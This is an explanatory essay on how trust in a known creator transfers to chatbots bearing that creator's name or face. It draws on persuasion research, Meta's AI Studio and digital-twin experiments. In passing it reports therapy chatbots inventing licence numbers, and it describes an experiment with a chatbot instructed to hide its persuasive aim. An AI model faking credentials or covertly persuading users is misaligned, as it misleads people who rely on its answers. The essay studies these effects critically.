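# User expertise as a safeguard when trust transfers from a creator to a chatbot

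## What does it mean for trust to pass from a creator to a chatbot?

A creator-linked chatbot uses the name, face, voice or brand of a creator its users already know. The creator can be an influencer, a celebrity, a professional such as a doctor, or a company. The chatbot often runs on a general-purpose language model that another firm trained, and the same model may well power chatbots under many other names. People who trust the creator may extend some of that trust to the chatbot, which researchers call trust transfer.

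A dietitian has followed a nutrition writer for years. The writer reads trials carefully, corrects her own mistakes in public and, as far as he can tell, has never praised a supplement for money. Then she launches a chatbot in her own name, which runs on a general-purpose model with written instructions and her old posts added. He asks it how much protein a patient with early kidney disease should eat, and it replies in her brisk tone with a figure in grams per kilogram of body weight. He could check the figure in two minutes, and he knows the subject well enough to notice if it were badly off. But he may not check, because the chatbot carries a name he has relied on for years with good results.

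Whether an expert user checks a chatbot's answers matters for safety because companies that offer chatbots commonly warn that the answers may be wrong and leave the final check to the user. This makes the user an oversight layer, a part of a safety arrangement meant to catch failures that the other parts miss. A user who knows the subject seems unusually well suited to that role. But if a trusted name makes him stop checking, the oversight layer is weakest for the chatbots people are most ready to believe. It is a hypothesis that a trusted name has this effect, and the user's knowledge could just as well protect him.

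### Where the idea of trust transfer comes from

In the late 1990s, researchers wanted to know why shoppers would buy from web stores they had never heard of. In *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, Stewart (1999) started from cognitive balance theory, according to which people prefer their attitudes towards connected things to agree. She proposed that shoppers could come to trust an unknown store through its connection with something they already trusted.

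*An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) uses a definition that still works well. Trust transfer occurs when a person bases her initial trust in an unknown target on her trust in something else that she relates to it. The word "initial" matters because the basis for trust can change. On the first day, the dietitian has only the writer's name to go on. After fifty conversations, he could have a record of the chatbot's own performance, but only if he has checked some of its answers. If he hasn't, his trust still rests largely on the name.

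Stewart and Zhang explain how trust transfers using an idea from social psychology. When one website links to another, a shopper may conclude that the two firms deal with each other and are similar, and so begin to see them as a single group. Psychologists call the quality of seeming like a single group "entitativity". People quickly form an impression of such a group and interpret new information to fit it, so a judgement about one member spreads to the others.

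To test this, they asked people to shop for a laptop. Each person visited a computing magazine's site, which earlier subjects had trusted, and the site of an unknown vendor. The first site each person visited had either no link to the second, a link labeled as an advertiser, or a link labeled as a partner. In a pretest with 114 usable responses, the partner link made the two firms look more closely connected than the advertiser link did. People who perceived more interaction between the firms also trusted the vendor somewhat more (a path coefficient of 0.21, where zero would mean no relation). Perceived similarity had no detectable effect on trust. Although this result comes from a single pretest about laptops, it slightly weakens the case for applying the theory to chatbots, because a chatbot that copies a writer's tone relies mainly on similarity.

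The cues in this research contained very little information about the goods. A logo with the word "partner" above it was enough to make two firms seem more closely connected. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) reports a related experiment in which a picture of a building on a store's website raised people's stated intention to buy from it.

Trust transfer can still be reasonable. A magazine that chooses its partners with care has done some vetting on the reader's behalf. It may also have something to lose, since Stewart and Zhang hypothesized that association with an unknown site could lower trust in the known one. If the same holds for chatbots, the nutrition writer has a reason to keep hers accurate, and her followers have some reason to count on that. But this inference is only as good as her control over what the chatbot tells people, which may be slight.

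### Credibility and persuasion

Source credibility is how expert and how honest an audience believes a source to be. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students the same articles attributed to different sources. They found that opinions at first moved further towards an article's position when the students considered its source trustworthy. An audience can judge a source's expertise and honesty differently, as when a dietitian thinks a supplement company's chemist is very knowledgeable but doesn't believe his advertising.

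The trustworthiness half of trust is harder to apply to a chatbot. The dietitian believes the writer is honest because she doesn't take money for praise. But a language model can confidently give a wrong figure without anybody having a bad motive, so even if he is right about her honesty, it doesn't protect him from this kind of error.

Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about how and why others try to influence him, and how to respond. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term in 1994. Persuasion knowledge lets the dietitian recognise a post with a discount code as an advertisement. Agent knowledge is narrower. It is what a person believes about the particular person or organisation trying to persuade him, in this case the writer.

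### A person, a company or a host

Three sorts of creator can stand behind a chatbot, and a user can infer different things about accuracy from each.

When a chatbot copies a person's likeness, the user can infer at most that she agreed to it and had some say in its setup, not that she has read its answers or that the model has her knowledge. For example, Fortune (2023) reporters tried Meta's early celebrity characters before their public release. The one with the face of the American football player Tom Brady seemed to have no information about TB12, Brady's own line of protein powders and snacks, and said it preferred pizza and wings. A Meta representative told the magazine that the public figures were like actors playing AIs, and that the resemblance was limited and mostly physical. The person may not even have consented. Chatbots on Meta's platforms presented themselves as Taylor Swift,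 Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without being labeled as parodies, according to HotHardware's *Meta Allegedly Made Flirty AI Chatbots Of Taylor Swift & Other Celebs*.

A company that puts its brand on a model is in a better position, at least if it trained the model. It can test and fix the model, and it suffers when the model fails in public, so its reputation does bear on the model's accuracy. But people may have formed their opinion of the company from its phones or search results, which don't show how well its model answers questions about kidney disease. Even if the model is accurate on average, that is weak evidence that any single answer is correct.

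The third sort of creator is a host, such as a bank, search engine or employer, that offers the chatbot as part of its own service. A host has usually chosen the supplier and may have supplied its own documents. A bank's chatbot can draw on the bank's own knowledge when it quotes the bank's fees, but the bank's name may not make its explanation of inheritance tax any more reliable. Businesses that use Meta's AI to chat with customers are also hosts. Meta labels the replies as AI-generated, warns that some may be inaccurate, and describes all guidance in them as suggestions that guarantee no outcome. The customer sees a familiar shop, but the firm that runs the AI has declined to vouch for its advice.

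Real products mix these. If the nutrition writer's chatbot is on Instagram, it has her likeness, runs on Meta's model and appears in an app that the dietitian opens every day. He might trust it because of any of these, and he may not know which.

### How a creator makes a chatbot: Meta's AI Studio

Meta first used the name AI Studio in September 2023 for the platform behind 28 of its own characters, 14 of them played by public figures (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Studio*). In July 2024 it opened AI Studio, built on Llama 3.1, to the US public. Anyone could invent an AI character, and Instagram creators could also set up a "creator AI", an extension of their own account that responds to direct messages and story replies (Meta, 2024). A character can also draw on its maker's reputation, as in one of Meta's showcase examples, a guide to local dining customs by the chef Marc Murphy.

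For characters, the instructions come partly from the creator and partly from Meta's software. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), the creator writes a short description of the character or picks a template, and the software generates a name, a tagline, avatars and a first draft of the rest. The creator then edits the instructions, which govern how the character behaves, and adds example responses for it to imitate. She can also list topics it must refuse to discuss and add web search.

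Most of the handbook's advice on writing these instructions is about personality and tone. On accuracy, Meta asks creators to make sure the example responses are accurate if the character is an expert on something. A character meant for the public then goes into a review queue. Meta refers creators of rejected characters to its policies page, so it is probably checking for rule-breaking more than for whether the nutrition advice is right.

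A creator AI draws on the creator's own material. The most detailed list of that material comes from Inro, a company that sells a competing kind of message automation, so it needs some care. *How to Create a Custom AI on Instagram with Meta AI Studio* lists posts, Reels (short videos), comments, Stories, broadcast channels and Threads posts, each of which the creator can switch on or off. The creator can also add facts about herself, topics to avoid and links to share. This fits Meta's shorter description. For the dietitian, this means some answers will draw on the writer's own work and others won't. If the writer never posted about kidney disease, the protein figure presumably comes from the general model, but it is given in the same tone as everything else.

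The writer would not easily find out, either. Inro reports that creators see total chats, total messages and positive feedback, but no transcripts. The dietitian trusts the writer in large part because she corrects mistakes in public, but she can't correct mistakes she never sees.

Meta promises that replies from creator AIs are "clearly labeled", and *Meta AI Studio*, a guide from the influencer-marketing firm Makeinfluence, adds that creators cannot switch the label off. The guide also cites Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Javier Pastor's *Instagram Creators Will Be Able to Chat With All Their Followers* notes that Meta also warned at the 2024 launch that some messages might be inaccurate or inappropriate.

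The dietitian learns from the label that the writer did not type the reply, but not whether she ever checked an answer like it or whether it came from her posts. A label also doesn't stop a chatbot from inventing credentials. According to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*, therapy chatbots on AI Studio made up licence numbers, which faked expertise, one of the two parts of source credibility.

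On 10 August 2026 Meta announced that people could no longer create or edit AI characters in AI Studio, as it turned to products built on its newer model, Muse Spark. Rijo describes AI Studio as winding down. Existing characters stay active, and Meta is moving them to its latest model infrastructure. The announcement mentions only characters, so it is unclear what will happen to creator AIs, which Meta had listed separately as a US beta. A chef who built a dining guide as a character in 2024 can no longer change its instructions, while Meta replaces the model that follows them. His followers may have come to trust the guide because of answers from the earlier model.

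Meta is still interested in speaking for creators, though. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta updates creator assistant chatbot* that Meta's creator assistant, launched in June 2026 to advise creators on their content, can now pick out relevant questions under a post and generate replies in the creator's voice. This moves model-written text from a separate chat into the comments, where followers are used to hearing from the creator personally.

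### What users know and what they do

The word "expert" is too coarse for the people reading these replies, because different kinds of knowledge would catch different failures. Domain expertise, or knowledge of the subject the chatbot advises on, would let the dietitian see that a protein figure is too high. It would help him less if the chatbot gave sound advice and then steered him towards one brand of protein powder. To notice that, he needs persuasion knowledge. Such steering is plausible because Meta advertised creator AIs as able to link followers to the creator's favourite brands.

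AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. It would lead him to suspect that a fluent reference might be invented, or that the writer's tone doesn't show she was involved. Some studies test people's AI literacy and others ask people to rate their own. The difference matters because a person can be confident about AI and wrong about it. The dietitian probably has a lot of domain expertise, an ordinary amount of persuasion knowledge and perhaps not much AI literacy. A finding about one of these doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

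Studies also differ in whether they measure stated trust in the chatbot, scrutiny of its outputs or reliance on them. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the chatbot when a researcher asks. Scrutiny is checking an output, whether by opening its sources, comparing it with one's own knowledge or asking the chatbot to justify it. Reliance is acting on the output, and over-reliance is acting on it when it is wrong.

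How much people say they trust a chatbot can easily differ from how much they check its answers. The dietitian might give the chatbot six out of seven on a trust scale and still look up every figure because his clinic requires it, or give it three and use the figure without checking because a patient is waiting. Stewart and Zhang used questionnaires to measure beliefs about the vendor and intention to buy. They did not measure whether anyone read the vendor's returns policy, and participants did not have to buy a laptop. Their work is evidence that links can shift stated trust, but the hypothesis about experts also requires evidence that links reduce checking.

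Reliance is also a poor measure of scrutiny. If the chatbot's figure is right, a dietitian who checked it and one who didn't will both use it. They will act differently only if the figure is wrong and the check exposes the error. In an experiment where the chatbot is always right, researchers therefore can't tell who checked its answers unless they also record who opened the sources.

Changes over time also complicate the measurement. Vigilance decay is a fall in scrutiny over time or with repeated use, whatever its cause. The dietitian may check the first ten answers, find them all sound and stop, which would be sensible given their good record. He may also stop because he is tired, or he may never have checked any. A researcher who first meets him on the hundredth day cannot tell which of these happened.

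## How could a trusted source switch off an expert's scrutiny?

The dietitian's knowledge protects him only if he applies it, and people often don't apply what they know. Consumer researchers found that customers who knew why sales clerks flatter people sometimes took the flattery at face value anyway. Their explanation, combined with a theory of persuasion from social psychology, suggests how a trusted name could stop an expert from checking. But the theory also counts against this idea, because it implies that experts should depend on the source less than other people do.

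### When an act becomes a persuasion attempt

Friestad and Wright (1994) complained in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their model, an agent tries to persuade a target, who has goals of her own. She responds by drawing on her persuasion knowledge, her agent knowledge and her topic knowledge, which is what she knows about the product or issue. A specialist's topic knowledge amounts to domain expertise.

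Suppose the nutrition writer posts about a protein powder and adds a discount code. The dietitian knows what is in the powder (topic), that a code often means a commission (persuasion) and that this writer has never seemed to take money for praise (agent). These can conflict. The code might lower his opinion of the writer, or he might think well enough of her to believe the code is just a favour to her readers.

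Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* records that consumers who know little about a topic, such as a new product, make up for it by relying more on persuasion knowledge. If the reverse also holds, experts who feel able to judge the content may give less thought to who produced it and why.

Friestad and Wright's most useful idea here is the change of meaning, which happens when someone starts to see a familiar kind of remark as a persuasion tactic and responds to it differently. For example, a car salesman mentions that he grew up in the same town as his customer, and she takes it as small talk. After two more salesmen have found something in common with her, she starts to hear such remarks as a technique. Chen Xing gives the example of sponsored posts on Instagram, which followers first read as a friend's recommendations and later, after learning about advertising disclosures,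 as attempts to sell.

A change of meaning can be mistaken, since the salesman may really have grown up there. It may also never happen, and until the target sees something as an attempt to persuade her, she has no reason to use what she knows about persuasion. When a dietitian asks a chatbot about protein intake, the figure it gives him doesn't look much like a sales pitch.

### Why people don't always suspect what they could

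In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed that when people start to suspect a salesperson is affected by how easily a persuasive motive comes to mind (accessibility) and how much attention they have to spare (cognitive capacity).

Capacity matters because people first form an impression of someone and then correct it in a separate step that takes effort. When a clerk compliments a customer, the customer immediately thinks the clerk is nice. A distracted customer may never go on to consider that the clerk probably works on commission.

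In Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, a clerk flattered a shopper either before the purchase, when a compliment could obviously help the sale, or afterwards, when the clerk had less to gain. The experiments compared people in the shopper's position, who were busy with the interaction, with people who only observed it. Both groups suspected a motive and thought the clerk less sincere when the flattery came before the purchase. When it came afterwards, the busy shoppers were less likely than the observers to suspect a motive.

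Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* lists further results relevant to experts. Even busy shoppers became more suspicious when the researchers first brought persuasive motives to mind in an unrelated context. If the researchers brought unrelated ideas to mind instead, even observers with attention to spare could fail to suspect the clerk. Thinking about motives triggered suspicion, but thinking about persuasion tactics in general did not.

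Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. A user could know every tactic and still not be on guard because it hasn't occurred to him that anyone wants something from the conversation.

According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of study notes on the same research, whether a motive comes to mind depends on a person's expectations and associations, and on how often and how recently they have thought of it. These factors all make a motive likely to come to mind at a used-car lot, and unlikely to in a chat about kidney disease under the name of a writer who doesn't sell anything. The dietitian is also busy, like the shopper. He is wording his question and thinking about his patient, so he has less attention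 free to wonder where the figure came from than a colleague reading over his shoulder would have.

Some evidence counts against part of this account. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main found that customers who received a compliment after buying something responded more negatively than the situation warranted, which she calls the sinister attribution error. A related paper, "Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion", which Florida State University (2007) publicised, examined whether customers come to distrust a clerk deliberately or automatically. In its experiment with 102 customers at a sunglasses kiosk, clerks flattered some customers before they bought, flattered others afterwards, and only chatted with a control group. To the extent that suspicion is automatic, even a distracted customer can have it.

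These results may weaken the claim that suspicion always needs spare attention, but they don't necessarily contradict the point about accessibility. People at a sales kiosk expect someone to sell them something, so the setting may have brought the clerk's motive to mind before she spoke. For chatbots, this would make the setting more important than how busy the user is. A dietitian might distrust a link to a shop even when tired, yet see nothing to suspect in a protein figure even when well rested.

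Suspicion may also fail to change what people do. *Sales and sincerity* (2008) reports experiments on buzz marketing, where companies try to spread recommendations by word of mouth. The researchers led some people to think of the exchange in terms of friendship and others in terms of a sale. The friendship group rated the recommender as less sincere, yet said they were more willing to follow the recommendation. Many followers feel friendly towards a creator they have read for years. If the result carries over, some of them would doubt a recommendation and follow it anyway.

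### What a credible source does to a reader's thinking

Suspicion of motives is only one reason to check a message, and the dietitian's main strength is that he knows nutrition. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) address whether people apply such knowledge to a message. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about a message's arguments in light of what one already knows.

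How much people elaborate on a message, or think through its arguments, depends on their motivation and ability. When people have both, they tend to follow the "central route" and judge the message on its merits. When they lack either, they tend to follow the "peripheral route" and rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Most cases fall between the two.

Petty and Cacioppo compare this to an exam. A student who has revised relates each question to what he remembers about the subject, while one who hasn't revised, or who doesn't care about the result, falls back on rules such as "the answer is seldom *a*". Expertise removes only the first reason for relying on such rules, lack of knowledge. The dietitian can still fall back on them if he isn't motivated to think about this particular answer.

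In this model, any feature of a situation, including a source's credibility, can influence people in several ways. The dietitian could use the writer's name as a shortcut and accept the figure without thinking about protein, because he considers her reliable.

Her name could also change how much he thinks. It might make checking seem unnecessary, or it might equally make him read more carefully, as people do with an author they respect. Both effects are consistent with the model's general principles.

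A third possibility is that he does think about the figure, but with a bias. The number seems high to him, and he starts looking for reasons it might be right. Maybe there's a new trial, or maybe she means patients who are losing muscle. An expert could be worse off than a novice here, since he knows enough to invent a good excuse.

Finally, her name could serve as evidence. Petty and Cacioppo treat any information that helps a person judge the merits of the case as an argument, and if a careful reader of trials vouches for a figure, that is relevant to whether it is right.

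Researchers can help distinguish these possibilities by recording which sources the dietitian opens. If her name works as a shortcut, the dietitian will open none. If it biases his thinking, he may open two guidelines and still accept the wrong figure.

In Petty and Cacioppo's model, cues such as the source matter less as a person's motivation and ability increase. Prior knowledge contributes to ability, so an expert should rely on the source less than an equally motivated novice. Petty and Cacioppo also assume that people put in more effort when it is more important to be right, and a dietitian planning a patient's diet has plenty at stake. By this reasoning, he should be among the people least likely to accept a figure because of its source.

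The hypothesis can then hold only if trust lowers an expert's motivation to check. The model allows for this, since Petty and Cacioppo expect people with high ability but low motivation to think little about the arguments. So a trusted name could switch off an expert's scrutiny if it lowered his motivation by more than his professional duties raised it. We can't tell from the model how often that happens.

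It is somewhat reassuring that opinions people form from a cue should fade sooner and give way more easily to a counterargument than opinions they have thought through. If the dietitian took the figure on trust, he should drop it quickly when a kidney specialist objects, but a specialist may never see it.

Petty and Cacioppo's model may not fit a chatbot's answers perfectly, because they mostly tested it with proposals that came with arguments, such as requiring college seniors to take comprehensive exams. When a chatbot gives only a figure in grams per kilogram, the reader has no arguments to examine and can check the figure only from memory or by looking something up.

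Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) also dispute that there are two routes. In their view, a speaker's expertise and the content of her message are both evidence, and people reason from both in the same way. If they are right, a dietitian who relies on the writer's name isn't necessarily thinking less. He may be reasoning from evidence about the writer, and the question is how good that evidence is when a chatbot gives the answer.

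### The argument, premise by premise

We can now state the case that a trusted name makes an expert stop checking:

1. The user's agent knowledge is about the creator.
2. The agent that answers him is the chatbot, which is not the creator.
3. The chatbot makes different errors from the creator, and different incentives lie behind its answers.
4. As the user reads an answer, no motive for misleading him comes to mind.
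5. If no such motive comes to mind, he doesn't apply his expertise to the answer.

It follows that he could have caught an error but doesn't try.

The first premise is true of the dietitian when he starts using the chatbot, and his expertise makes it more of a problem. He read what the writer wrote about trials he knew and saw that she got them right, so he has better grounds for trusting her than most of her followers have, and probably trusts her more firmly. In a sense he has already done his checking, but he checked her work and not the chatbot's.

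There is some evidence that people's opinions of a real person carry over to an imitation. In *Influencer Marketing Effectiveness*, Pan (2025) found that AI replicas of real people did better than invented AI characters on the traits that usually make influencers persuasive, but didn't produce significantly more engagement.

On the other hand, according to Chen Xing's notes on Friestad and Wright's model, consumers are more motivated to evaluate an agent who is unfamiliar, or who is familiar but does something new. Launching a chatbot is new, but if the chatbot answers in the same message window and brisk tone as the writer, it may not feel new enough to prompt users to evaluate it.

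The second premise, that the chatbot is a different agent from the writer, is truer of some answers than of others. *Assessing AI receptivity through a persuasion knowledge lens* (Watson, Valsesia and Segal, 2024) does treat AI as a persuasion agent. The chatbot also composes answers the writer has never seen, whereas she can read a book before she publishes it. The case for calling the chatbot only her instrument, as her books are, is stronger when an answer stays close to something she wrote, which the kidney answer probably doesn't.

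The third premise is better supported for errors than for incentives. A careful writer who is asked about a kidney patient might reply that it isn't her field. A language model may give a figure instead, and the dietitian's experience of the writer's mistakes doesn't help him recognize that kind of mistake. As for incentives, the company that runs the platform may want people to keep chatting, and the creator may want them to click on her links, but both may also want the answers to be right. The argument doesn't depend on bad incentives, because honest errors are enough to harm a patient.

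A recent experiment is relevant to the fourth premise. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. A control group saw no disclosure, a second group saw a prominent label marking the chatbot as AI, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

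Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, 13.1 with the label alone, and only 6.3 when the instructions were shown. People who saw the instructions also reported more awareness that someone had tried to persuade them, and mentally argued back more. The label alone had none of these effects, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

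This fits the fourth premise well. The conversation was presented to participants as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, which was an obvious hint at the motive, yet stating the motive explicitly made a large difference. This also suggests that the labels on creator-linked chatbots won't bring a motive to mind. But the experiment measured political opinions and didn't test experts looking up figures.

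For the dietitian, whether the fourth premise holds depends on what he asks the chatbot. If it recommends a brand of protein powder with a link, he will probably suspect a commission. If it gives a protein figure, there may be no motive for him to detect, however good he is at reading advertisements.

The problem is with the fifth premise, because suspicion is only one of the reasons people check things. The dietitian may look up the figure because his clinic requires it, because a mistake would hurt his patient, or because the number looks odd. He can notice an odd number without deciding to be vigilant. Suppose the guideline he works from gives 0.8 grams per kilogram. If the chatbot answers 2.0, he'll probably question it at once, no matter whose name is on the answer. If it answers 1.0, the number looks reasonable, and he'll find the error only if he deliberately compares it with the guideline.

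So the fifth premise is too strong. A weaker version, in which a user with no suspicion makes fewer deliberate checks, is much easier to believe. It leads to the narrower conclusion that an expert who trusts the creator would still catch gross errors but would miss some of the subtle ones that only an expert could have caught.

Even if each premise is true, the argument may not show that a creator's name reduces checking, because its last two premises could be just as true of a chatbot without a famous name. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot didn't rely on anyone's reputation, and it still moved people by more than 12 points. If users of an anonymous chatbot also rarely think of a motive, a creator's name can't reduce their suspicion much further.

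The creator's name must therefore add something, most likely a positive reason to believe the answer. Researchers could test this by showing dietitians the same subtly wrong answer with and without the creator's name on the chatbot, and counting how many look it up in each case. Repeating the test with novices would show whether expertise makes the name matter less, as Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts.

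### When it makes sense to defer

Someone could accept a repaired version of this argument and still deny that the dietitian has done anything wrong. He relies on laboratory results, textbooks and colleagues every day without checking them, and he couldn't do his job otherwise. Miller and colleagues, whom Petty and Cacioppo quote, argue similarly that because people have limited time and attention, it may be irrational to scrutinise every message that challenges their views. The writer has earned the dietitian's trust through years of good work. She would also be embarrassed if her chatbot gave bad advice, so she has a reason to vet it, which gives him a reason to believe it.

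A dietitian might even defer to a writer because he has thought hard about what she stands to gain and decided that she gains most from being accurate. In doing so he uses his persuasion knowledge, but *Priming Skepticism*, a paper in *Psychology & Marketing*, points out that this knowledge also includes an understanding of tactics that people trust and believe, so using it doesn't necessarily make them more sceptical.

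This reply is right that an expert who accepts an answer without checking it hasn't in itself made a mistake, and that a study that counts every unchecked answer as a failure would measure the wrong thing. But it relies on the writer's reputation to make the chatbot accurate, which works only if errors hurt her in some way, she finds out about them, and she can fix them.

These conditions sometimes hold. For example, the writer might have a kidney specialist put a hundred typical questions to the chatbot before launch, compare the answers with current guidelines, and repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. Users could then reasonably treat the writer's name as evidence about the chatbot. Liability can have a similar effect. A bank that has to honour whatever fee its chatbot quotes has a strong reason to get the fees right, even if few customers would complain in public. It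 also helps if users can report a wrong figure to someone who can fix it within days and warn the others who received it, which is close to how the writer handles her own mistakes.

In other cases, a creator's reputation is weak evidence that the chatbot is accurate. Creators on Meta's AI Studio can't correct errors they never see, even if they care about them. A business whose terms describe the chatbot's guidance as mere suggestions is trying to avoid the consequences of errors. A new model can also replace the one a creator tested. And some reputations have little to do with accuracy, so a footballer's fans won't think much less of him if a character with his face is wrong about protein.

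Reputation is also a weak safeguard because errors damage it only when somebody notices them. If a patient eats somewhat too much protein for a year, nothing dramatic happens, and nobody is likely to trace the problem back to a chat. Dietitians are the people best placed to notice the wrong figure. If they all defer to the writer because they assume she would have heard about any mistakes, she hears about none and keeps her good name whether or not the chatbot is accurate. A few experts who check the chatbot's answers and can report what they find might be enough to keep it accurate for everyone else.

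The dietitian also has less reason to defer than most of the writer's followers do. A follower with no training may have no good way to check the figure and would struggle to interpret a guideline if she found one, whereas the dietitian can check it in two minutes. How much the check matters depends on how he will use the answer. He could reasonably accept the chatbot's figure for the protein in a bowl of lentils and still look up the figure for his patient.

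## How much trust does a familiar name or face add to a chatbot?

A creator's name can lead experts to check a chatbot's answers less only if it first makes the chatbot more believable. Researchers have tested whether it does by giving people nearly the same service under different identities. They mostly find that a familiar identity raises trust ratings, but the gain depends on what the chatbot is compared with, and it doesn't always change what people intend to do.

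### The same service with a famous face

In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with digital twins, which are avatars that copy a particular person and can be controlled by an AI or a human. When the twin looked like a celebrity, people thought it more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, and engaged with it more, even though the likeness did not improve the service.

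The group's 2023 conference paper, *Celebrity at Your Service*, describes an experiment with a customer service agent that looked like the actor Hugh Jackman. Participants who perceived the agent as a celebrity rated its ability, benevolence and integrity higher and were more inclined to use the service.

The higher rating for ability is the strangest of these results. People may get some sense of Jackman's kindness from his public image, but acting in films is no evidence that he can sort out a refund. His fame seems to have improved people's opinion of the agent overall, even in areas where it was irrelevant. The nutrition writer's reputation is relevant to nutrition, but if fame works this way, the dietitian may also trust the writer's chatbot on subjects the writer has never covered.

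Both papers also examined mistakes. People often lose confidence in software quickly after seeing it make an error, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A celebrity's likeness made this reaction milder. In the conference paper, an error did the same damage whether participants were dealing with an AI or a human behind the avatar.

*IU Kelley professors study possibilities of AI technology* (Indiana Daily Student, 2023) reports that in one part of the research, participants watched a video of a digital celebrity making a mistake. The mistake was obvious, so participants didn't have to find it, and the result provides little evidence about whether a famous face makes errors harder to notice. It is more relevant to what happens after the dietitian finds an error. If he catches the chatbot giving a wrong figure for potassium, he may excuse the error because of the writer's name and go on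 trusting its figures for protein.

The same researchers also tested health advice, using either a digital Jackman or an unknown digital human to deliver a message about skin cancer. Alan Dennis, one of the researchers, presented the results at a seminar described in University of Warwick's *Remaking Public Service*. Celebrity and interactivity both increased trust in the message, and people who trusted it more had stronger intentions to follow the advice, for example by getting a skin check.

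Jackman campaigns on skin cancer, according to Iowa State University's profile of Yuan, so his reputation was relevant here. The extra trust was also useful, because getting a skin check is good advice. But an experiment with good advice can't show whether people would have followed bad advice from the same face. The group's summary, Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, mentions user manipulation as an ethical concern.

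There is some reason to doubt that just any human face would have had these effects. *Less Artificial, More Intelligent*, a study of digital humans in customer service, found that digital humans with communication problems aroused more affinity than ordinary chatbots but were otherwise similar to them. Still, a famous actor's avatar differs from a stranger's in looks and voice as well as reputation, and any of these could affect the ratings.

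### The same face with a different description

Pan avoided this problem by changing only the description. In the first of two experiments, women recruited online watched a short clip of an influencer called Lila selling a formal handbag. One group saw a real woman. The other two groups saw the same AI-generated video, but one group read that it showed a digital copy of a real influencer, and the other read that it showed a character not based on a real person.

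| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Real influencer | AI clone | Invented AI character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | 3.33 | 3.19 | 2.72 |
| Competence | 3.61 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Warmth | 3.88 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Engagement | 2.19 | 1.88 | 1.65 |

The claim that a real person was behind the video raised its credibility score by almost half a point. The scale also included questions about how attractive and stylish the influencer was, so it measured more than expertise and honesty. The clone scored slightly higher than the invented character on engagement (people's wish to follow, comment on, share or recommend the content), but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.20).

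Pan excluded 103 of the 386 attentive participants because they misidentified the kind of influencer they had seen. This left 104 people in the clone group but only 75 in the invented-character group. Excluding people after they saw the video can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, so the exact size of the difference is doubtful.

The second experiment lost far fewer people this way and ended with 332 participants, who watched Lila sell either sunglasses or headphones. Participants again rated the clone more credible than the invented character, but not significantly warmer or more competent. Overall, it also did no better on engagement or intention to buy. The average bid for sunglasses was higher when the clone sold them (£14.86, compared with £10.11 for the invented character), but the average bid for headphones was lower (£15.78, compared with £24.13). A human original seems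 to make an AI influencer more credible but not always more persuasive.

However, the participants had no existing trust in Lila to transfer to the clone, because they only learned of her from the description. Pan's results therefore show only the value of having a real person behind an AI. The dietitian has trusted the writer for years, and that trust may add more than this, but we can't tell how much from these experiments.

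They also don't establish why the human original helps. Research led by Luca Cascio Rizzo, summarised in USC Marshall's *Why AI Influencers Work Better with a Human Friend*, found that an AI influencer seems more human and more trustworthy when people see it interacting with a real person. A human original might also help by making the AI seem more human, without any trust transferring from the person to the AI.

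Researchers could separate these explanations by making a chatbot of someone the participants distrust. It should do worse than a chatbot of an invented character if trust and distrust transfer, but better if any connection to a real person helps.

### Celebrities and experts

The dietitian follows the writer for her expertise, so a copy of an expert is closer to his situation than a copy of a film star. Qi, Wang and Tang (2026), in *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase*, compared digital twins of celebrities, digital twins of experts, and lifelike digital humans that weren't twins of public figures. They distinguished cognitive trust, roughly a judgement that someone is competent and reliable, from emotional trust, which is more a feeling of comfort with them.

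Celebrity twins made product recommendations more effective mainly through emotional trust, while expert twins did so through both emotional trust and trust in their competence. This matters for checking because someone can feel warmly towards a footballer's chatbot and still doubt its arithmetic, but believing that a chatbot is competent gives them a reason not to check it.

These advantages depended on how intelligent the digital human was. When its intelligence was high, expert twins gained the most cognitive trust, and both kinds of twin gained more emotional trust than the digital human without a famous identity. When its intelligence was low, that digital human gained more emotional trust than the twins, and identity made no significant difference to cognitive trust.

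This seems to conflict with the finding that people forgive a celebrity's digital twin for its mistakes. They may excuse a single error but not a conversation that is dull throughout, especially if they compare the twin with the real celebrity. A famous name doesn't help every chatbot equally. It probably helps most with a fluent modern model, which seems intelligent even when it gets a number wrong.

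### A chatbot with a university's logo

A chatbot can also gain trust from the reputation of its company or host. Hannah Bailey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, argues that AI answers gain credibility just by appearing in tools people already trust, such as search engines and email (Bailey, 2025, *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*). Her article is an opinion piece, but a German university had already provided something close to a test case.

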